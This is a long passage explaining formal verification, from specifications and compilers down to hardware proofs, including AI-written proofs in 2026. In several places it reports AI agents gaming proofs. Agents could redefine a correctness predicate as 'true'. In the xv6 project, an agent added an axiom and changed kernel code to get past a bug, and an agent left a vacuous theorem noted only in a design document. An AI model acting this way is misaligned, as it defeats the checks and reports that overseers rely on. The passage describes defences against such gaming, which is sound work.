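If an agent changes the definition of `transfer_is_correct` to `true`, this line stays the same, but any program satisfies it. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes a check for such changes that covers every definition the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The check uses a tool called the Lean Comparator and runs in a clean environment that the agent can't reach.

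A specification can also change when it is translated. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate 1,007 Verus specifications before they could translate them into Lean, and agents wrote 239 of the new versions. Tests with correct and incorrect outputs confirmed 658. An AI agent compared the other 349 with the originals, though in some groups it checked only a sample. It found no weakened specifications, but this was a model's judgement rather than a mechanical check.

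### Separating the authors

Freezing a specification also preserves any misreading in it. If one model writes the specification and another writes the code from the original request, a misreading by one of them may cause the proof to fail. Maji (2026) tested this in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, using the eligibility rules of clinical trials, such as limits on a patient's age. One model turned the rules into a Dafny specification, and another wrote a program to decide who was eligible.

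When both models received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text, 50 of 52 programs passed verification at the first attempt, but the shared list gave the models no chance to interpret the text differently. Maji then had each model read the text for itself. With GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, in both roles, the program matched the specification for only 59.3 per cent of the documents. With a newer pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, the figure was 34.4 per cent. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which were for one model to read literally and the other to infer limits that the text only implied.

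A specification and a program written by separate authors are also not always independent. In one case in Maji's experiment, the program met the specification by calling it. Dafny correctly accepted the program, because it returned whatever the specification computed. The agreement gave no evidence that the second model had read the rules in the same way as the first.

Disagreement is useful because it leads a person to a passage that two readers understood differently. TiCoder's questions work similarly with competing programs. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially between two copies of one model, because both might read "over 65" as including patients aged exactly 65. The proof would then pass with the wrong limit in both the program and the specification.

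## Proving source code, trusting a compiler, or proving machine code

Even with a good specification of `transfer`, someone has to decide whether to prove its source code or its machine code correct. A compiler turns the source code into the machine code that a processor runs. A proof about the source code is shorter and easier to follow, but it may not hold for the running program if the compiler has a bug. A proof about the machine code does not depend on the compiler, but it is much longer.

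For a RISC-V processor, a compiler might turn the two lines of `transfer` into seven instructions:

```
ld   a3, 0(a0)     # load the paying account's balance
sub  a3, a3, a2    # subtract the amount
sd   a3, 0(a0)     # store the result
ld   a3, 0(a1)     # load the receiving account's balance
add  a3, a3, a2    # add the amount
sd   a3, 0(a1)     # store the result
ret                # return to the caller
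```

The registers `a0` and `a1` contain the addresses of the two balances, and `a2` contains the amount. A specification of this code needs to include facts that a source language often guarantees, such as that both addresses point to balances, that neither store overwrites the program's instructions, and that `ret` returns to the right address.

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it says, and that the proof does not itself cover. It always includes the specification, the proof checker and the processor. The rest depends on what the proof is about:

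| Proof about | What else has to be right |
|---|---|
| A separate model of the program | The match between model and source code, and the compiler |
| Source code | The formal model of the programming language, and the compiler |
| Source code, with a verified compiler | The formal model of the language, the assembler and the linker |
| Source code, with a check of each compilation | The formal model of the language, and the checking tool |
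| Machine code | The formal model of the instructions and the operating system |

### Models and copies of the program

Category Labs began its proofs about the Monad blockchain when it had only a design document, and found its first bug within a few weeks. The company notes in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that this proof was about a model of the balance checks. The team later proved the real C++ function equivalent to that model.

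The CPython project has no such proof. Instead, Andrews and Zhang had each Lean copy tested against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the work. A copy that differs from the original on one input in four billion would probably pass these tests, and a theorem about it would then be false for the real function.

### From Rust to Lean

A tool called Aeneas replaces the copying with a mechanical translation from Rust to Lean. Microsoft uses it on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and the Azure cloud service. In Rust, `transfer` could look like this:

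```
fn transfer(payer: &mut u64, payee: &mut u64, amount: u64) {
    *payer -= amount;
    *payee += amount;
}
```

The type `&mut u64` means that the caller lends the function a 64-bit number, which the function may change. Rust does not let any other code use the number in the meantime, so `payer` and `payee` can't be the same account. Because of this rule, Aeneas can leave out memory addresses altogether. Its translation takes the old balances and returns the new ones. Slightly simplified, it is:

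```
def transfer (payer payee amount : U64) : Result (U64 × U64) := do
  let payer1 ← payer - amount
  let payee1 ← payee + amount
  ok (payer1, payee1)
```

`Result` allows for the possibility that the function panics, which is Rust's term for stopping with an error. For starting balances $a$ and $b$ and an amount $m$, the theorem to prove is

$$m \le a \;\land\; b + m < 2^{64} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{transfer}(a, b, m) = \text{ok}\,(a - m,\; b + m)$$

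This rules out overflow as well as a wrong result. It needs no condition that the accounts are different, because Rust enforces that. It also needs no frame condition that Carol's balance stays unchanged, because the Lean function has no access to it.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company applied this to SHA-3, a method for computing digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. Both are already in test versions of Windows. The Lean specifications follow the public standards closely enough for a reviewer to compare them line by line. They also run as programs, so the team can try them on the official test data.

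One part of ML-KEM, for example, transforms a list of 256 numbers using three nested loops. The Lean specification has the same three loops. The Rust version changes the list in place and, on some processors, uses instructions that handle several numbers at once. Microsoft proved that for every valid list, the Rust function finishes without panicking and gives the result the specification requires.

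The proofs rely on models of these special instructions. Some are short, carefully reviewed specifications in Lean. Others are Rust programs, which engineers can test against the processor's documentation. Aeneas translates the code for each type of processor separately and then combines the results, so one theorem covers all the variants.

The source code does not have to change to suit the proof, which matters to a company with a lot of existing code. But the guarantee for the Windows version still depends on Aeneas, the instruction models and the Rust compiler being correct. Claude recently found a seven-year-old bug in the Rust compiler. The theorems also do not cover timing. A compiler can add a branch to code that had none, and the running time can then reveal part of a secret key.

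### How often compilers are wrong

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr described Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers. Each program printed a number computed from the final values of its variables, so if two compiled versions printed different numbers, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others.

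CompCert, the C compiler verified in Rocq, did far better. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote it as a chain of small translation steps and proved each step correct. If $S$ is a source program and $M$ the assembly code that CompCert produces from it, the main theorem is

$$\text{compile}(S) = \text{ok}\; M \;\land\; \text{safe}(S) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{behaviours}(M) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(S)$$

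A behaviour here is a run's whole sequence of inputs and outputs, along with whether the run finishes. The theorem is an example of refinement, a proved relation in which a higher-level description allows every behaviour of a lower-level one. A proof that all behaviours of $S$ meet a specification therefore also applies to those of $M$.

The condition $\text{safe}(S)$ means that the program never does anything that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array or letting a signed integer overflow. Suppose a programmer uses `if (b + m < b)` to check whether adding `m` to Bob's balance `b` overflows. A C compiler may assume that signed integers never overflow and simplify the test to `if (m < 0)`, which no longer detects overflow. The compiler has followed the standard, so the mistake is in the source code. A proof about C code therefore has to show that the program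 has no undefined behavior.

The theorem also guarantees nothing when CompCert reports an error instead of producing code. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so people still need tests to find out whether the compiler is useful.

The Csmith team spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no wrong code from its verified translation steps, although they had found such errors in all the other compilers. The bugs they did find were outside what the proof covered. Some were in the part that first reads the C program, which had no proof at the time. In another case, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction with the offset −44,432, but the instruction only has room for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, a limit missing from the formal model of the processor. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction, so the error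 did not silently produce a faulty program.

This is good evidence that verifying a compiler removes the bugs that the proof covers. However, CompCert compiles only C, and the code it produces is usually slower than that of leading compilers at their highest optimization settings, so most software still depends on an unverified compiler.

### Checking one compilation at a time

Translation validation leaves the compiler unverified and checks its output after each run. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced the method in 1998. A validator takes the program before and after compilation and tries to prove that the two behave the same way.

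For example, a compiler may replace a division by 2 with a right shift, which moves all the bits of a number one place and is faster. For 7, both give 3. For −1, division in C rounds towards zero and gives 0, while the shift gives −1. A validator asks a solver such as Z3 whether any $x$ satisfies

$$x / 2 \;\ne\; x \gg 1$$

where $\gg$ is the shift. The solver answers with a number such as −1, which proves that the compiler made a mistake. A correct compiler adds 1 to negative numbers before the shift, and then the solver finds no counterexample.

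Loops are harder, because the validator has to match each iteration of the original loop to the compiled loop. If it can't, it may reject a correct compilation. Alive2, a validator for the LLVM compiler system, avoids this problem by checking a limited number of iterations, so it can miss bugs that appear only in later ones. Nuno Lopes, Regehr and colleagues reported in 2021 that Alive2 had found 47 new bugs in LLVM, which the standard Rust compiler uses.

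A validator does not depend on how the compiler works, so a team can keep its usual compiler and upgrade it freely. The team has to rerun the check for every new version of the program, and the validator is part of the trusted computing base unless somebody proves it correct. In CompCert, unverified code selects which values to keep in registers, and a verified validator checks the result. Translation validation also extends the seL4 proof down to machine code.

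### Why prove the binary directly?

A binary is the file of machine code that a computer runs. Zellic, a security company, is building tools to verify binaries for x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that this makes the trusted computing base smaller, because it removes the compiler and replaces the model of a whole programming language with a simpler model of machine instructions. One set of tools also works for programs in any language, including hand-written machine code.

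The main disadvantage is the size of the proofs, which matters most when the computer that runs the program has to check the proof first. This happens in proof-carrying code, where a supplier delivers a program with a proof that it is safe. *Keel* (2026) applies this idea to eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. The kernel's automatic verifier sometimes rejects safe programs, and Keel lets them in if they come with a proof. An earlier project, ExoBPF, produced very large proofs and shut down. With another tool, VEP, programmers annotate and verify C code, and the tool then compiles the annotations and proofs along with the program.

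Size is less of an obstacle if nobody has to check the proof right away. AI agents can write millions of lines that no person will read, and a proof checker can check them once. Two large projects in the autumn of 2026 worked this way.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source software. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has one or more short test programs that pass the fuzzer's input to the library. A test for code that reads payment requests might be:

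```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Payment p;
    if (parse_payment(data, size, &p))
        assert(p.amount >= 0);
    return 0;
}
```

The bytes in `data` come from the fuzzer, and a run fails if the program crashes, commits a memory error or reaches the `assert` with a negative amount. To turn the test into a theorem, the team compiled it with its library into a single RISC-V program and replaced the fuzzer's choices with "every input":

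$$\forall d:\quad |d| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{run}(\text{program}, d)\ \text{exits normally}$$

Here $|d|$ is the length of the input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "exits normally" excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all. A proof relies on facts that hold at each point in the program, like the invariant in Hoare's division example. One such fact might be that the program's position in the input never passes the end.

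Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Within a few weeks, the proofs covered 239 tests in 123 libraries. The material Anthropic is publishing also includes specifications that Claude tried and failed to prove.

Many proof attempts failed at first because the program had a bug. If a proof needs the position to stay inside the input, and some input moves it past the end, no proof exists and the failed step shows where to look. OpenNET names one vulnerability in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of a block of memory. Other bugs were logic errors. Claude wrote patches, and in those cases the theorem applies to the patched program, so users of an older version do not benefit until they upgrade.

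How much each theorem guarantees depends on the test behind it. With the `assert` line, the theorem about payments would guarantee that the code never accepts an amount of −30. Without that line, the code could turn a payment of 30 into one of 3,000 and still satisfy the theorem. In one case in the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published zlib standard, which is a much stronger result than a proof that the code doesn't crash.

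The model of the computer is also limited to programs that run alone as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and all their libraries built in. It includes a model of Linux rather than the real system. OpenNET notes that errors could still come from several threads running at once, libraries loaded at startup, or faulty hardware.

A more practical limit is that few people run these exact binaries, which are for RISC-V and use musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage that Leip quotes, that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger version. The proofs are still useful evidence about the source code, because a bug in the source would normally appear on every processor. But they do not rule out a mistake by the compiler that produces the x86 version, and one reason to work with binaries was to avoid having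 to trust compilers.

Zellic's work indicates how much harder the usual setting is. Before reaching its own code, a simple C program executes about ten times as many different instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V. The string comparison function has 316 instructions in the x86 version that Zellic had to handle and 14 in the RISC-V version.

By the end of October, Zellic had a proof that covers complete runs of one x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it. Every run that reaches the program's own code ends in the specified way. The theorem doesn't rule out a crash before that point. It assumes one processor model, and it assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory.

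### Signal's protocol in machine code

Google DeepMind's project went beyond crashes and proved security properties of Signal, the messaging app. Signal's library `libsignal` uses a handshake called PQXDH to let two phones agree on a first secret key. A mechanism called the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as people exchange messages. In Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), *AlphaProof Code*, the team presents proofs of these properties:

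- **Handshake secrecy:** an attacker cannot learn the key that the two phones agree on.
- **Authentication:** a message that seems to come from Alice does come from Alice.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft of keys, the conversation becomes secure again once the phones have exchanged new ones.

One AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean with human guidance. Other agents, working on their own, wrote proofs about machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that nearly all phones use. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so the agents could not succeed by weakening what they had to prove.

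There were two kinds of proof, symbolic and computational. A symbolic proof assumes perfect cryptography, so an attacker can copy, delay or replace an encrypted message but can read it only with the key. A computational proof is more realistic, because it treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with limited computing power. It shows that the attacker's chance of success is tiny if the basic encryption methods are as strong as cryptographers believe.

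According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover message secrecy and authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. For a future attacker with a quantum computer, a symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret. The guarantee against someone recording messages now and decrypting them in 20 years is therefore narrower and rests on idealised cryptography.

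The binary was a small command-line program that the team built around `libsignal` to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The proof does not cover key generation or other parts of the library, such as group chats. If a phone produced keys that an attacker could guess, the attacker could read its messages even though the theorems were true. The Signal app on a phone also contains a different binary. Its code for these functions may be the same in every important way, but nobody has proved that.

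To check the specifications, the team put two old bugs back into test versions, and the agents proved that each version violated a security theorem. Cryptographers had often proved protocols secure on paper, but Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

### How many lines?

Published accounts give different sizes for both projects. For Signal, the summary attached to Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives more than three million lines of Lean. A German news report from the same day, Schock (2026), *AlphaProof Code*, gives more than six million, and the paper gives about 6.5 million. The figures are consistent, since 6.5 million exceeds both minimums. The lowest may be an earlier count or cover only part of the work. The paper's figure is the most precise and the best one to use.

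The difference is larger for the 123 libraries. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of Rocq, while Keles writes of a billion. OpenNET also reports that one proof, for a binary with 18,000 instructions, is about 600,000 lines long. At that size, 239 proofs would total 143 million lines, so 180 million is plausible if some proofs were much larger. A billion would require an average of four million lines per proof, which is hard to reconcile with the 600,000-line example. The billion might include abandoned drafts or just be an imprecise figure.

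These totals are a poor guide to how much a person has to check. For Signal, the 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model, or one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours to read the trusted lines. The agents also flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for closer human review. If "codebase" means the Lean code, that is 65,000 lines, more than twice the trusted part.

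### What the proofs cost

The table compares these projects with seL4, the best-known system verified by hand. The first ratio is from *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

| Project | Size of the code | Lines of proof | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, by hand | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line of C | 20 person-years |
| One typical library test, by Claude | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction | A few weeks for all 239 tests |
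| Signal program, by Gemini agents | Part of `libsignal`, in machine code | 6.5 million | 250 per trusted line | Four weeks |

Claude's ratio is per machine instruction, while seL4's is per line of C. A line of C often becomes several instructions, as in `transfer`, where two lines become six instructions and a return. At five instructions per line, Claude's 33 lines of proof per instruction would be 165 per line of C, about seven times as many as for seL4. The seL4 proof also establishes far more, because it covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, not only the absence of crashes. So the AI proofs are longer but establish less. That would have been too much work for human authors, but it matters less when a machine writes and checks every line.

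The saving in human time is large even on cautious assumptions. The Signal paper has nine authors. If all nine worked full-time for the four weeks, that would be 36 person-weeks, or about 3 per cent of the time that seL4 took. The real figure could be lower, because authors often have other work. It could also be higher, because other people may have helped and the team also had to develop its agents and machine model.

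The computing cost is harder to estimate. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. If a line of proof averages ten tokens, the 180 million lines of Rocq come to 1.8 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost $45,000, or about $190 per test. This leaves out the model's reasoning and failed attempts, which could easily multiply the cost. Serbanuta and colleagues' theorems about competition problems, which involve smaller programs, had an actual cost of about $1.35 each.

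### When the code changes

Most software changes every few weeks, so the first proof is only part of the work. If the bank adds a fee of 1 penny to `transfer`, the team has to change the function's postcondition and its proof. In a source-level proof, code that calls `transfer` relies only on its contract, so the team has to recheck only the places where the fee matters. If a programmer rewrites the body without changing what it does, every caller's proof stays valid.

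Microsoft builds this into its normal work on SymCrypt. When the Rust code changes, Aeneas translates it again and Lean reruns the old proofs. If one fails, either the proof needs an update or the change has introduced a bug. AI agents repair many of the proofs without needing to edit the Rust code, and Lean checks whatever they write. A web page for each function shows its preconditions, its guarantees and the models it relies on, so programmers who don't know Lean can notice when a guarantee has become too weak. Microsoft says that agents greatly speed up work that used to take specialists months, but it gives no figures.

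A binary can change even when the source code does not. Adding one instruction near the start of a program moves everything after it to a new address. A new compiler version may use different registers or reorder the instructions. A proof that refers to exact addresses and registers would then fail in hundreds of places, although the program still does the same thing. Giving each function its own theorem, with its address left as a variable, can reduce the number of failures, but a function still needs a new proof if any of its instructions change.

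AI agents can redo this work and can often reuse much of the old proof, but the delay is a problem. If Signal had to release an urgent security fix, it could not wait four weeks for a new proof, so its users would temporarily run an unverified version. If the fix were small, a source-level proof with translation validation would suit such a program better, since the team would repair a few short proofs and a tool would check the new binary automatically. Direct proofs of binaries make more sense for code that rarely changes, machine code without usable source, and software where a compiler bug could do serious harm.

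## Extending proofs from software down to hardware

A proof about machine code assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as the instruction set defines it, but processors have bugs too. In 1994, people discovered that Intel's Pentium divided some numbers incorrectly, and the recall cost the company $475 million. Engineers describe a processor in a language such as Verilog, and tools turn the description into a circuit. Because the description has a precise meaning, people can prove that it implements the instruction set, and then combine this proof with the ones about the software.

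### How the layers join

The join relies on refinement. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, write $A \sqsubseteq B$ when $A$ refines $B$, and use two rules:

$$A \sqsubseteq B \;\land\; B \sqsubseteq C \;\Rightarrow\; A \sqsubseteq C$$

$$A \sqsubseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; K[A] \sqsubseteq K[B]$$

The first rule lets people chain proofs. The second lets them replace a part of a larger system $K$ with that part's specification.

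For `transfer`, let $S$ be the specification, $s$ the source code and $m$ the machine code. Let $I(m)$ be an ideal machine that runs $m$ exactly as the instruction set $I$ defines, and let $H(m)$ be the real circuit with $m$ in its memory. Three proofs then form a chain:

$$H(m) \;\sqsubseteq\; I(m) \;\sqsubseteq\; s \;\sqsubseteq\; S$$

The first link is a proof about the processor. The second comes from a verified compiler or a check of one compilation, and the third is an ordinary proof about source code. Together they give $H(m) \sqsubseteq S$, so the circuit running the seven instructions of `transfer` moves the money as the bank specified. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, point out that readers then need to trust only the proof checker and the top and bottom of the stack, because proofs cover everything in between.

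The compiler's and processor's proofs can be combined into a result that doesn't mention the instruction set only if both use the same definition of it. On RISC-V, for example, a signed division by zero gives −1, and on ARM it gives 0. If the compiler's proof assumed 0 and the processor's proof established −1, both proofs would be valid, but a program that relied on getting 0 would fail. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter et al., 2021) describes such mismatches as a common source of bugs, since the developers of neighbouring layers often work from subtly different assumptions.

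Such a mismatch turned up in xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proved its kernel correct against the official RISC-V definition, which is written in a language called Sail. A RISC-V processor can either record which pages of memory a program has used or interrupt the kernel so that the kernel can record them. The standard makes interrupting the kernel the default, but QEMU, the emulator on which people had tested xv6, starts with the processor recording the pages. xv6 never changed the setting, so on hardware that followed the standard, it would have received interruptions that it had no code to handle.

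Translating a definition can also change its meaning. When an AI agent moved the xv6 proofs from Rocq to Lean, it found that the Lean version of the RISC-V definition differed from the Sail original. In Sail, "A and B" skips B if A is false, but the Lean version ran B anyway, along with any side effects.

In the worst case, a proof about software assumes something about the hardware that no machine can satisfy. CakeML is a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, and its main theorem assumed a list of facts about the machine that would run the compiled code. When Lööw and colleagues tried to prove those facts for a particular processor, they found that the assumptions about memory addresses were contradictory, so the published theorem applied to no machine. The problem was easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it before they attempted the proof.

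### The first stacks

Computational Logic, a company in Texas, described the first verified stack in 1989. The stack included a processor and two compilers for simple languages resembling Pascal and Lisp. The chip maker LSI Logic later manufactured a version of the processor. A related proof covered Kit, a small kernel for an idealised machine. J Moore, one of the stack's architects, later called its languages "too simple to be of practical use". Programs could not read input or print output, and the verified compilers could not run on the verified processor.

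Verisoft, a German project of the 2000s, was more ambitious. Its processor, VAMP, could execute instructions out of order, and the stack above it included a compiler for a subset of C, a microkernel and an email client. The proofs had gaps between layers. An unverified tool translated the processor into Verilog, and only the compiler's code generator, about 1,500 lines, had a proof of its implementation. A successor project tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one computer, but did not finish.

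### seL4, from specification to binary

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system core that keeps programs apart and passes messages between them. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed its proof in Isabelle in 2009, after 20 person-years of work. Their proof has two refinement steps. The top specification leaves some choices open. For example, it lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run. A more detailed version fixes the rule for choosing, and the C code carries out the rule with efficient data structures. The final theorem is that the C code does only what the top specification allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes or reads past the end of an array.

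This proof assumed that the compiler was correct. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the assumption for the ARM version without verifying the compiler, GCC. One tool translated the compiled kernel into mathematical functions and proved that they matched it, using a formal model of ARM instructions. Another tool exported the C code in a similar form, using the same definition of C as the 2009 proof so that the two proofs would connect. SMT solvers then compared the two versions function by function. The method handled the kernel as compiled by an unmodified GCC at its first optimisation level, and most of the kernel at the second.

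The binary proof leaves out hand-written assembly code and the memory accesses that control devices. Kaashoek and Zeldovich list other limits of the verified kernel. It runs on a single core and mostly checks for interrupts at a few chosen points. The proof also assumes that the kernel manages the processor's cache of address translations properly, and it excludes devices that write to memory directly.

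In 2016, Ronghui Gu, Zhong Shao and colleagues at Yale verified CertiKOS, a kernel of about 6,500 lines that runs on several cores. They divided it into many thin layers, each of which refines the one above. They proved that any user program behaves the same on the real kernel as on the kernel's specification, but they did not verify a user program. Their model of the machine leaves out both devices that write to memory and the hardware that looks up address translations.

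### Theorems that reach the circuit

CakeML was the first realistic compiler to run on a verified processor with one theorem covering the whole stack. Lööw and colleagues designed a simple processor, Silver, and proved that its Verilog code implements its instruction set. For `wc`, a program that counts words, the theorem assumes that the compiled program is in memory and the input is at most about 5 MB. Under those conditions, the circuit eventually halts, having output either the whole correct answer or only the beginning of it. If it reports success, the output is the whole answer.

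Those two outcomes differ because a program may run out of memory. The first programs on Silver stopped unexpectedly because the memory layout was slightly wrong and the startup checks reported this as a lack of memory. The theorem allowed programs to stop for lack of memory, so only running them exposed the fault.

Silver shows how slow a system with a complete proof can be. Compiling a one-line program took two or three seconds on an Intel processor and about four hours on Silver. The stack had no operating system, and Lööw and colleagues still had to trust the commercial tool that turned Verilog into a circuit, the memory chips, and a separate ARM processor running Linux that loaded the programs.

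MIT's 2021 lightbulb controller switches a light on and off in response to network messages. Erbsen and colleagues combined its application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor into one mathematical object in Coq. *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, a talk by Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter, describes how the team also ran the verified software on ordinary hardware, and ordinary software on the verified hardware. These runs could reveal a misreading of the RISC-V standard, which the theorem could not. If the team had misread the standard, the verified parts would still have worked with each other, but probably not with the ordinary ones.

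Erbsen and others followed it in 2024 with a cryptographic server that opens a garage door when it receives an authenticated message. Its theorem connects network packets and elliptic-curve mathematics to machine code, and bounds the program's memory use. Both systems run a single program on one core, without an operating system or interrupts.

Parfait, also from 2024, added proofs of secrecy. Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT and New York University used it to verify hardware security modules, small devices that keep a secret key and use it to sign documents. Ordinary refinement does not protect secrets, because a device can meet its specification and still leak them. For example, a specification might let a device answer after either one second or two. A device that takes one second when the first bit of its key is 0, and two seconds when it is 1, meets that specification, but anyone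 who times the answer learns the bit.

Parfait therefore uses a stronger relation, in which the circuit's outputs at every clock cycle must reveal no more than the specification does. One of its devices has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog, but its specification is only 40 lines. The proof does not cover leaks below the level of clock cycles, such as changes in the chip's power use.

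### The AI-written proofs of 2026

AI agents have since made much larger proofs practical. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which become 8,725 machine instructions. It runs on several cores, has a file system that survives power cuts, and works with a disk that writes directly to memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not design it to suit a proof. They proved a theorem about the whole computer, including the kernel and seven user programs. If someone types `echo hello world`, the console can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem covers every order in which the cores and devices might act. It also covers restarts, so a file saved properly before a power cut must still have the right contents afterwards.

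The theorem would hold even for a computer that never printed anything, so a separate test ran xv6 to check that the system responds. The theorem also does not rule out leaks of secret data from one process to another.

The project took 102 days. Even if both researchers worked every day, that is about 0.56 person-years, or a 36th of the effort seL4 took. Claude wrote nearly all of the proof, which has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and the subscriptions cost less than $3,000. The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program, and one in the official RISC-V definition. The RISC-V bug could bring back a page of memory that another core had just removed.

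The agents needed firm direction. One of them changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get past a bug it had not recognised. At one point the theorem about crashes was vacuous because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers only learned of it when they asked whether all the work was complete.

The researchers also moved the binary proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time, but one took more than 12 hours. This suggests that for a kernel of this size, proving the binary directly need not delay an urgent fix by much.

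Lee and Kang designed a RISC-V processor that executes instructions out of order, as most fast processors do. They proved that any number of its cores sharing a memory behave only as a formal definition of the RISC-V instruction set allows. They designed the specifications, and AI agents wrote most of the Rocq proofs. One agent also found that an intermediate specification wrongly allowed behaviour that the layer above it did not. The proof leaves out caches and some of the techniques that make commercial processors fast.

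It would be natural to run the verified kernel on the verified processor, but the two theorems do not join. Suppose one core writes Bob's new balance and then sets a flag to announce it. Another core reads the flag and then the balance. It may find the flag set and still get the old balance, for one of two reasons:

- The second core read the balance before it read the flag.
- The first core's two writes reached memory in the opposite order.

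The definition in the xv6 proof allows only the first problem, but Lee and Kang's processor can cause both. So code that prevents the first but not the second could have a valid proof and still fail on this processor. The processor also lacks the instruction that xv6 uses to clear old program code from the instruction cache. To join the theorems, someone would have to prove the kernel again under the weaker rules or change the processor.

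*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one person working with a group of AI agents went from application to chip design in five weeks. The stack includes a small compiler, a program that switches between tasks, and a RISC-V processor. Hickey reports what was checked at each link rather than a single theorem covering the whole stack. Lean checked some links, while others depend on a solver that compares two descriptions of a circuit. In the design as first submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, came from descriptions that Lean had checked. Agents wrote the rest directly in Verilog. The manufacturer expects to deliver the chip in May 2027.

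### Why complete stacks are small

The systems divide according to the processor they run on:

| System | Software in the proof | Lowest layer in the proof | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational Logic | Two simple compilers | Logic gates | Built for the project |
| Verisoft | Microkernel, email client | Logic gates | Built for the project |
| seL4 | Kernel, 8,700 lines | Machine code | Commercial ARM |
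| CertiKOS | Kernel, 6,500 lines | Assembly code | Commercial x86 |
| CakeML on Silver | Compiler, small tools | Verilog | Built for the project |
| MIT lightbulb | One controller | Circuit description | Built at MIT |
| Parfait | Signing device, 2,300 lines | Verilog | Small open-source design |
| xv6 | Kernel, 6,657 lines, and seven programs | Machine code | RISC-V, if it fits the model |

Software meant for others to use needs a fast processor, and the makers of fast processors usually keep their designs secret. Outsiders can't prove anything about a circuit without seeing its description, so their proofs about software stop at the instruction set. A recent industrial example is Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates customers' programs in the company's cloud. Amazon announced proofs of its correctness and security in 2025, and University of Washington's *Isabelle/HOL* describes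 it as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Even the behaviour that software can observe is hard to specify precisely. *Sockeye* (2025) notes that the manuals for modern chips run to thousands of pages of informal text.

The other obstacle has been effort. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses seL4 to estimate that the work grows with the square of the program's size. If seL4's 10,000 or so lines took 20 person-years, a program of $n$ lines would take

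$$20 \times \left(\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)^2 \text{ person-years}$$

One plausible reason is that every function has to preserve every invariant. A program twice as long has about twice as many functions and invariants, so there are about four times as many things to prove. The formula gives 320 million person-years for Linux's 40 million lines.

It gives about 9 person-years for xv6, but the work took at most 0.56, so it was at least 16 times faster. With the same speed-up, verifying Linux would still take 20 million person-years. That figure is very uncertain, because it extrapolates from one kernel to a program 4,000 times as large. Much of Linux also consists of mostly unrelated drivers, so their proofs could be largely separate.

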